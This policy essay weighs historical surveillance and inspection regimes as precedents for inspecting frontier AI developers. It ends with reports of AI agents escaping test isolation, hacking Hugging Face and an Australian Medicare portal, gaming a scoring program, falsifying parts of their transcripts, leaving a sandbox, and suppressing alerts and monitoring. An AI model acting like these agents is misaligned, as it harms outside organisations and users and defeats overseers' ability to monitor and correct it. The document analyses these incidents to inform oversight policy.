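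The authorities had received many warnings. A Senate staff chronology on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) begins with families telling the police in 1989 that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting people. That November, members murdered a lawyer who represented the families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993, neighbours of an Aum building complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. The police took samples of what turned out to be the anthrax slurry, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In November 1994, soil from outside another Aum site contained sarin residue.

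The police finally prepared raids in March 1995, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* indicates that Asahara learned of them two days before the attack. Foreign agencies had also overlooked the group. In FAS's *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an American counterterrorism officer admits that Aum was not "on anybody's radar screen", although it had offices in the United States.

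Danzig's team called the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", yet found that the occasional police action badly disrupted the weapons work. In 1990, the police arrested three leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Members thought the arrests meant a raid was coming, and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not resume the biological work until 1992, about two years later.

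Japan adopted a monitoring law in December 1999. *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*, CESNUR's collection of press reports, includes complaints from lawmakers that the bills had received less than 20 hours of discussion. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Control of Organizations* (1999) is nevertheless fairly careful. It covers only organisations whose members have committed or attempted indiscriminate mass murder as part of the organisation's activities. At an intelligence agency's request, a separate commission decides whether to place such a group under surveillance for up to three years at a time. Every three months, the group must then report its members' names and addresses, its land and buildings, and its finances. Officers may enter its premises and examine documents, but may not use this power for criminal investigations. If the danger becomes hard to judge because the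 group refuses inspection or files false reports, the commission can close its buildings or stop its donations for up to six months.

Aum members challenged the surveillance law in court. The Japan Times' *State surveillance of Aum constitutional* reports that a Tokyo judge upheld it in 2004 because of the "grave and irrecoverable damage" that mass murder causes.

The surveillance continues. According to 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026), a Japanese news report, the commission has renewed it eight times, and on 2 November 2026 the agency asked for a ninth renewal. Officers had carried out 106 inspections since January 2024. In October, nine officers spent more than seven hours in a building in Yokohama, where the report says they found photographs of Asahara and recordings or texts of his sermons, but does not mention any weapons.

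A lack of weapons could mean that inspection deters the successor groups or that they are no longer dangerous, and inspectors can't tell which. The legal test also makes it hard for the surveillance to end. One permitted ground is that the ringleader of the murders still influences the group. Japan executed the ringleader, Asahara, in 2018, but the agency says he still has "absolute influence". A splinter group, Hikari no Wa, says it has broken with him, and the agency replies that the group is only hiding its devotion. It is hard to see what the group could show inspectors to refute that. A court removed Hikari no Wa from surveillance in 2017, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2019.

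### Telephone records after 11 September 2001

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, American officials feared that more attackers were already in the country. Some intelligence estimates in 2002 put the number of trained al-Qaeda operatives in the United States as high as 5,000. The FBI acknowledged in an internal 2005 report that it had not found a single true sleeper cell. Jihadist attackers killed roughly 100 people in the United States in the two decades after the 2001 attacks.

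The NSA secretly began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk within weeks of the attacks. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. From 2006, the secret court that Congress had created in 1978 approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that practically all call records were relevant, because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them.

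The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related activities. That figure covered both the phone records programme and a separate one aimed at foreigners abroad, and only 13 of the 54 cases were connected to the United States.

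The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported on the programme in January 2014. The phone records had played some part in 12 of the 54 cases. The Board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, or had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

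Officials also argued that, after an attack abroad, the records could reassure investigators by showing that the attackers had no contacts in the United States. That has some value, but the Board did not think it was enough to justify keeping everyone's records. Three of its five members also concluded that the programme was unlawful, and two disagreed.

The NSA also had trouble following its own rules. It checked incoming records against an alert list of phone numbers, but in early 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the required standard of suspicion.

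Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the replacement programme, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two steps of an approved number. The Board's 2020 report found that this programme had cost $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two of them contained information that the FBI did not already have, and one of those two led to an investigation. The NSA closed the programme in 2019, after finding that it had received records it had no right to hold, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

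The "lone wolf" provision lapsed on the same day. Congress had passed it in 2004 so that investigators could use national security wiretaps against a foreigner suspected of terrorism without connecting him to any group. It covered almost exactly the kind of person the small-group argument is about, someone who acts without an organisation. The Justice Department told Congress in 2019 that it had never used the power, so fifteen years of having it produced no evidence that it was necessary. Ordinary criminal warrants may have been sufficient, or such people may rarely have come to the department's attention before they acted.

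Officials already knew about some of the people involved in the attacks of 2001. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, held an American visa, but did not have him put on a watchlist until August 2001. In 2014 the Board concluded that finding him would not have required everyone's phone records.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The phone records programme produced so little partly because plotters are extremely rare. Suppose that 100 plotters live among 100 million people, and that a test correctly flags 99% of plotters and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. The test would flag 99 plotters and about one million other people, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a plotter.

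If investigators spent ten hours on each alarm, they would need ten million hours, or a year's work from about 5,000 people. The test would produce as many true alarms as false ones only if it wrongly flagged just one innocent person in a million. No known method of predicting terrorism from people's records is close to that accurate.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. An equally accurate test of everyone the first one flagged would then leave 98 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people under suspicion. But errors usually overlap. For example, a journalist who often calls militants would probably look suspicious in both her phone records and her travel records.

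Even if the NSA never tested the whole population, its searches could expand from one suspect to a large population. Analysts started from numbers that they had reason to suspect, and they used fewer than 300 such numbers in 2012, but the rules then allowed them to follow calls through three steps. If each phone has 75 new contacts, three steps from one suspect lead to 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers.

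The table applies the same 99% test to three situations. The numbers of real cases are invented to show the effect.

| Who is checked | Number checked | Real cases | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole population | 100 million | 100 | 99 | About 1 million |
| People named in specific tips | 1,000 | 10 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Known firms | 10 | 2 | About 2 | About 0.1 |

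When investigators screen only people named in tips, half the alarms are real, because informants have already narrowed the pool of suspects. False alarms hardly matter when there are only ten firms to inspect. If two of the ten were faulty, even an inspection that was right only 80% of the time would on average find 1.6 of them and wrongly accuse 1.6 of the other eight. Inspectors could recheck all the flagged firms within weeks.

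Inspectors of frontier developers know in advance which companies to visit, so they don't have to guess from someone's calls or reading habits whether he might be dangerous. A wrongly suspected company also has lawyers and can defend itself. These differences are a strong reason to treat the inspection of developers differently from the surveillance of citizens.

The advantage disappears if inspectors use the company to search for dangerous customers, because a service with 100 million users brings back the original problem of monitoring a large population. Inspecting ten firms also can't reveal an eleventh that inspectors don't know about.

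### What the spending bought

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart tested American spending on domestic security against the methods that governments use for other hazards. A security measure is worth its cost if

*p* × *L* × *R* ≥ *C*

where *p* is the number of attacks expected in a year without the measure, *L* is the loss from each, *R* is the share of that loss the measure prevents, and *C* is its yearly cost.

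Mueller and Stewart put the increase in American counterterrorism spending since 2001 at about $75 billion a year and generously assumed that it cut losses by 45%. If a typical attack would do $100 million in damage, like a successful car bomb in Times Square, the spending would pay for itself only if the country faced 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. They also calculated that terrorism killed about one American in 3.5 million each year from 1970 to 2007, including those killed in the 2001 attacks.

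The result depends heavily on *L*. The same spending breaks even at five attacks every six years if each does $200 billion in damage, roughly the scale of the 2001 attacks. It breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 60 for a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. Someone who accepts Bostrom's worry about a pathogen that kills billions could therefore use the formula to defend a very large budget.

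But the 45% figure would then need a new justification, because much of the money paid for measures such as guards and airport screening, which would do little against a pathogen. A government can't combine the size of the worst disaster from one threat with the effectiveness of its measures against another. Mueller and Stewart's method requires officials to state both numbers for the same threat, which American officials seldom did after 2001.

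### What recurs, and where Aum differs

Each of these fears began with real violence. In the American cases, the authorities then extended their monitoring from the people who committed it to people who resembled them in some way, such as by holding similar opinions or appearing in the same call records. Police agencies have a reason to do this, because the public hears about it when they fail to watch someone who later plants a bomb, but rarely finds out when they secretly watch ten thousand harmless people. This secrecy also explains why burglars and a leaker did more than supervisors to expose COINTELPRO and the phone records programme.

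A government could remove part of this incentive by making the monitoring public and naming its targets, as Japan's 1999 law does. As far as the public record shows, monitoring under the law has not spread from Aum to other unpopular religions, and the commission must decide every three years whether to renew it. It has done so eight times, which suggests that an expiry date does little by itself when the law lets an agency cite the same old facts each time. The agency's latest request also gives local residents' fear as a reason to continue, though such fear can last long after a group has stopped being dangerous.

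The history of Aum before 1995 is harder to reconcile with a general distrust of monitoring, and critics of surveillance who cite only Palmer and Hoover leave it out. Aum was a small group that wanted to kill as many people as possible, had the money to try, and kept trying after repeated failures. More attention from the police would probably have saved lives.

But the police did not need to search a population to find Aum, because they already had its name and address, complaints from relatives and neighbours, a missing family and samples in storage. They held back partly because Aum was a registered religious body and Japan's pre-war government had abused its power by persecuting religions. Their caution protected murderers for years. The signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since the police receive complaints about many strange groups, but few of those cases involve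 both chemical smells and critics who disappear.

Given what the police knew in 1993, when the neighbours complained about the smell, the 1999 law would not have let them enter the building. Its powers apply only after a group has committed or attempted mass murder as defined in the law. An inspection regime meant to prevent a first catastrophe needs an earlier trigger, such as a dangerous material or activity, and would therefore also cover people who have done nothing wrong.

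## How states came to inspect laboratories and dangerous materials

Unlike Japan's law on Aum Shinrikyo, laws on laboratories, nuclear plants and chemical stores allow inspections before anyone has been harmed. Officials can decide whom to inspect without judging people's opinions the way the police did when they monitored political groups. Together with bank supervision, these laws are the closest precedents for inspecting frontier developers.

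Every comparison with AI is affected by licensing. A nuclear operator must admit inspectors to keep its licence. AI developers need no licence, so a state that wants access has to threaten some other penalty, as the European Union does with fines.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that the attacks killed five people and made 17 others ill. Doctors gave antibiotics to about 10,000 more people as a precaution, and a postal centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

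The letters ended with "Allah is great", but investigators could not tell whether a state, a terrorist group or one person had sent them. They considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, including Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. The press named him in 2002. The FBI eventually ruled him out, and the government paid $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

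Genetic analysis narrowed the search. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. A few of the colonies grown from them looked unusual, and scientists developed tests for mutations that caused this. The FBI then collected Ames samples from laboratories around the world and looked for the same mutations. It traced the spores to a flask that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army laboratory, had created and looked after. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the laboratory kept it. The Department of Justice concluded that Ivins had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

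The FBI asked the National Academies to review the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The reviewers also could not determine how much skill the attacker needed, or whether preparing the spores took days or months. They took no view on Ivins's guilt. The Department of Justice had other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

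If the department is right, the attacker was a trusted expert in the government's own defence programme. He needed only a tiny sample from the flask, because bacteria multiply. An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but counting anthrax vials is much less likely to reveal a theft. Model weights are similar, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Access records were more useful than a count would have been, because once investigators had settled on one flask, they could use the records to narrow the suspects to the few people who could have reached it.

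### The select agent rules

In 1995, a man with white supremacist connections bought plague bacteria by mail order. The following year, the US Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer, but a laboratory that kept anthrax without transferring it did not have to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted who could have access to the listed agents and strengthened oversight of them, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

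Under the rules that followed, a laboratory must register before holding a "select agent", one of the pathogens or toxins on the list. It must also name a responsible official, keep an inventory and record who enters. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

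These checks would probably not have stopped Ivins. He had no criminal record, and he kept his access for years after the rules took effect. The Department of Justice cites emails from before the attacks in which he described worsening mental health problems. In 2012, the government began requiring laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff are suitable, both before they get access and while they have it.

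A list is easy to apply but has gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the programme covers the complete genomes of listed viruses but not shorter dangerous sequences. Someone who obtained the parts separately could stay outside the rules until they assembled the full genome.

*Pathogen Security* describes a warning by two scientists, Casadevall and Relman, that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this concern in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, and compared the counts with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

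Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But authors began leaving the field faster, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much funding as before.

The rules probably explain only part of the increase. The government also greatly expanded biodefence funding at the same time, and a sudden rise in funding often pays for new buildings and inexperienced teams before it produces papers. Still, the study shows why growth in a field is poor evidence that monitoring costs little. AI companies could keep expanding under inspection while getting noticeably less research from each dollar.

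### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. According to the agency's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*, they visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed known faults. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. There are about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

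The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, lets inspectors examine the company's premises, activities and records that relate to the licence. The company must give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Inspectors get "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to regular employees' access, subject to identity and safety checks, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. No outside assessor of an AI developer is known to have access this broad.

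The programme began in 1978, a year before the worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the instruments indicated that it was closed. The operators believed the reactor had enough water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. People nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effect on their health.

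An inspector in the control room would have seen the same misleading instruments. A similar problem has already occurred on a small scale in AI, when a software setting made Anthropic's monitoring system misclassify what its agents were doing. Inspectors who rely on a developer's instruments will share the developer's mistakes, so they need some way to test those instruments.

After the accident, the regulator required better equipment and training, told plants to report significant events immediately, and opened an operations centre staffed day and night. It also expanded the resident programme to at least two inspectors per plant and began publishing regular assessments of each company. No American commercial plant has had as serious an accident since. Inspectors may have helped, but so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much.

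Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that the regulator is considering an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, and by 56% for emergency preparedness. The resident inspectors would stay. The commissioners had not yet approved the cuts when Nilsen wrote in March. A senior official defended them by saying that inspections of mature programmes turn up few problems, but an inspection employee said that inspectors had found significant faults the plants had missed.

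When inspectors find few problems, the plants may not need so many visits, or they may be well run partly because they expect inspections. The regulator could learn which by cutting inspection hours at some randomly chosen plants and later inspecting all the plants equally thoroughly.

### Chemical plants and a programme that lapsed

The United States began regulating security at chemical plants in 2007, although terrorists had not carried out a major attack on a plant there. Officials feared such an attack after 11 September 2001, and the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, had shown that a gas leak from a single plant could kill thousands of people.

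The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains how the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) worked. A site with more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them. If officials judged the site high-risk, the owner had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, staff vetting and incident reporting. Officials approved the plan and inspected the site, but the owner chose the measures.

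The agency in charge was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is unrelated to the AI testing centre CAISI. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, writes that CISA screened more than 40,000 sites and identified 3,200 as high-risk. Its inspectors made about 160 visits a month and found security gaps on more than a third of them. Most monitoring programmes offer weaker evidence of their usefulness, but Murray, who ran this one, does not say how serious the gaps were.

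The programme relied on owners to report where the chemicals were. In 2013, a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It had held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but its owner had never reported it to the programme. Officials enforcing an AI reporting law could likewise miss a developer that did not report, unless they had another source of information, such as records from chip sellers or computing clusters.

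Congress let CISA's chemical security programme expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses, kept out newcomers and duplicated other agencies' work. Congress's auditors had found some overlap with six other federal programmes, as well as possible gaps where the law exempted certain sites. A September 2025 copy of CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* still carried a notice that the agency could not inspect companies or enforce the rules.

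Four months after the lapse, Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals without the government's knowledge. She also wrote that CISA would probably have caught a known or suspected terrorist in that time by checking employees' names against a watchlist. That claim looks too strong, because the checks began in late 2015 and had found a little over ten people with possible terrorist links, or about one every eight months. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one in four months is about 40%. The chance would be higher if matches had become more frequent as the checks expanded.

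### Examiners inside banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, but bank examiners did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis despite their extensive access. Before the crisis, federal agencies kept teams of examiners at the largest American banks year-round, and the examiners could read internal reports and question managers.

A Senate investigation in 2011 found that the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, over five years, but had not forced the bank to fix its lending. The bank's fees supplied up to 15% of the agency's revenue. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

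The danger was harder to see at Citigroup, which had kept about $43 billion of exposure to the supposedly safest slices of complex mortgage investments. Rating agencies had given these slices their top grade, and the bank treated the chance of a loss as tiny. Its chief executive told the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he did not know about these holdings until the autumn of 2007. Examiners had the right to ask about the holdings, but they needed a reason to distrust a top rating.

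The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not done better. His 2009 report described staff who were reluctant to challenge their superiors or the banks. One employee told him that colleagues began to side with the bank they supervised within three weeks of arriving.

More access would not have helped at either bank. Washington Mutual's supervisor lacked the will to act on what it knew, and Citigroup's examiners did not question an assumption that most of the industry shared. Examiners at an AI developer could easily face both problems, especially if every leading company used the same flawed test and believed the result.

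### What carries over to AI

Inspection is easier when the hazard can be measured, people agree on what counts as safe, and inspectors understand what they see and don't depend on the company. The table compares the regimes on these points.

| Regime | Measurable hazard | Settled safety standard | Skilled inspectors | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Yes for identity, less so for quantity | Mostly | Yes, from a small pool of specialists | Mixed, since the government also runs laboratories |
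| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes for dose limits; the rest is in dispute | Yes, but many staff are leaving | Strong rules for inspectors; the agency's own independence is in doubt |
| Chemical plants, until 2023 | Yes | Partly; owners chose how to meet the aims | Yes | Fairly good |
| Large banks before 2008 | Partly | Partly; the rules understated some risks | Mixed | Weak |
| Frontier AI | Partly | For some security practices, not for model behaviour | Few in the US government, more in Britain | Possible, but nobody has secured it |

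AI has no equivalent of the millirem, a unit of radiation dose. Officials can measure training compute accurately, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Testing whether a model can complete a hacking task is a more direct measure, but the result may change when the developer gives the model new tools. In this respect AI is more like banking than nuclear power, because the danger depends heavily on what the product connects to.

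Even nuclear safety standards are not completely settled. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (*NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards*, 2026), a principle Fortune (2026) describes as 50 years old. The Commission would keep the numerical dose limits, so inspectors could still tell when a plant had exceeded one. AI inspectors have no such limit for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use inside a company.

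Inspectors could still check how a company protects its weights, vets its staff and records access, since other industries have long experience with these tasks. The chemical programme is probably the best example to follow for now. A developer would write a plan to meet broad aims set in law, and inspectors would check that the plan was adequate and that the company followed it. They would have much less basis for ordering a company to stop using a model because of how it might behave.

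Employing enough skilled inspectors looks affordable. Even at $1 million a year each, including support, two inspectors at each of ten developers would cost $20 million a year. That is twice CAISI's budget, but very little next to what the companies spend. Recruiting them would be harder. The nuclear regulator hires people who have served on the Navy's reactors, as well as engineers from industry and new graduates, then trains and examines them. AI has no comparable public service to recruit from, and an inspector who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to criticise it.

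Skilled staff are also easy to lose. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had lost about 500 more employees than it hired over two years. According to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, an NRC commissioner told senators that the most experienced people were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

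A shortage of experts can also make oversight less independent. Early in the anthrax investigation, the FBI needed the Army laboratory's help, and Ivins himself examined powder from one of the letters. A government that borrowed staff from AI companies to inspect AI companies would run a similar risk.

Some protections for inspectors are easy to copy. The nuclear regulator limits its inspectors to seven years at one plant, requires them to disclose earlier relationships with the plant's staff, and discourages them from joining social events with those staff. These rules protect inspectors from pressure by the company but not by their own government. The White House budget office can now review the regulator's safety rules, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Nilsen that the president's orders had "essentially broken" the agency's independence. Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer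 santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* reports that after 2028 plants will run the mock commando attacks that the agency now conducts, under the agency's oversight.

An AI inspectorate would face similar pressure, since the US government buys the companies' products and wants them to beat foreign rivals. Its funding would matter too. Fees need not corrupt an inspector, and the nuclear regulator collects most of its budget from the industry. Washington Mutual's supervisor was in a weaker position because it relied heavily on one company for fees, and a bank could switch regulators by changing its charter. With so few frontier developers, each would pay a large share of the inspectorate's fees, so Congress would do better to set the fees in law or fund the inspectorate from taxes.

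## The evidence of danger from frontier developers

Whether AI developers need inspectors also depends on how dangerous their work has been. In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers broke into outside organisations' systems during training or testing. As far as anyone knows, these incidents hurt nobody and did limited damage, but developers sometimes took weeks or months to notice them or tell anyone.

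Evidence supports monitoring directly when it shows that a developer had information outsiders needed, and that an official with a right to that information could have acted sooner. Evidence that a model can or will do something dangerous supports monitoring indirectly, because testers can often learn this without regular access to the company. Forecasts and rumours are weak evidence for or against monitoring.

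### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in these tests got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

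OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), finds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them, but they misunderstood how it worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort did not improve their scores.

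This is the best evidence about any of the incidents, because outsiders read the records. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so the raw records were not fully reliable. METR also had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and it says these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material, though METR found that OpenAI removed nothing important except what the report marks as removed.

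### The warnings before the attack

The incident is direct evidence for monitoring, as OpenAI's own timeline shows. On 26 May, some agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and others used strangers' login details to write to Hugging Face. An internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the cyber tests, and they advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet the next day.

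On 20 July, 55 days after the events of 26 May, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

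OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it expanded that system after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might have changed nothing, since the staff who received the 27 June alert let the test continue. A government inspector with the same alert could easily have made the same decision.

An inspector might have connected the evidence better. One team had seen the unauthorised internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Someone who regularly spoke to both groups would have had good reason to ask why the tests were resuming so soon.

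### The Medicare portal and the search for other cases

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened individual records. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's work, says OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August. OpenAI notified the Australian agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a mailbox that staff checked once a day. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister in person but did not mention the intrusion. Another OpenAI executive later told a parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

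This is the clearest case for a reporting duty, because the company knew about the intrusion for about five weeks without telling the victim. But the duty would have to work across borders, since a prompt report to American officials would have helped Australia only if those officials had passed it on.

OpenAI has since been searching its old records for similar events. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. newmoney's *AI agents* reports that a sixth Australian government site later joined the list, after OpenAI found that in June agents had obtained unpublished data on past bushfires from New South Wales. OpenAI stresses that a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in or saw private information.

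The search covers 50 petabytes of data and costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, CAISI would spend its annual budget in 20 days. A government agency therefore couldn't realistically do such a search itself, but it could require the developer to do it and then check a sample of the results.

The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint puts the number OpenAI had made public at 27. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.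 The largest figure probably includes many trivial events, and not all of the 80 were successful attacks. If a reporting law defined incidents loosely, officials would receive more reports than they could handle, but a narrow definition might have excluded the Medicare intrusion.

If the complaint is accurate, a state that could subpoena a developer learned of about three times as many cases as the public knew about. This is direct evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves a lot out. But the complaint also claims that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of the incidents. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

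Other states knew even less, and fifteen of them jointly demanded information from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model behind the attack in July, but according to OpenAI, the model was an internal prototype. The error may be only loose wording, but whether the public could use the model is a basic fact about the case.

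### Anthropic, Meta and the September pause

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, and that a malicious software package made by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic found a fourth case of a model entering another organisation's systems without permission. Cross's *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026) names Meta as another company whose agents left a test environment and reached outside systems.

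These cases show that developers other than OpenAI have the problem too. They are less direct evidence for monitoring than the Medicare case, because a misconfigured test is an ordinary engineering error that a developer can find with its own checks. An outside inspector might have caught the error before the test started, just as METR's employee found a faulty setting at Anthropic in March. A reporting deadline would have mattered only if the companies had found the error and then waited to report it.

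On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got out of its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. OpenAI had strengthened its security by then. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

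Pausing training is expensive, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI was worried than any public statement. OpenAI itself decided to pause within days, and an inspector would probably not have made that happen much sooner. But an inspector could have confirmed the pause and checked what had changed before training resumed.

### Incidents since October

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside image-hosting sites. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI did not say when this happened. OpenAI could not warn the people affected because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts. The leak was small, but it shows that a developer's agents can harm its own users.

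Early the same month, OpenAI made a more worrying disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is direct evidence in favor of outside checks on internal models, since a developer whose monitoring is off may not detect the problems it should report.

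The evidence for other recent claims is much weaker. The AI company Cohere said that a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions the claim without independent confirmation.

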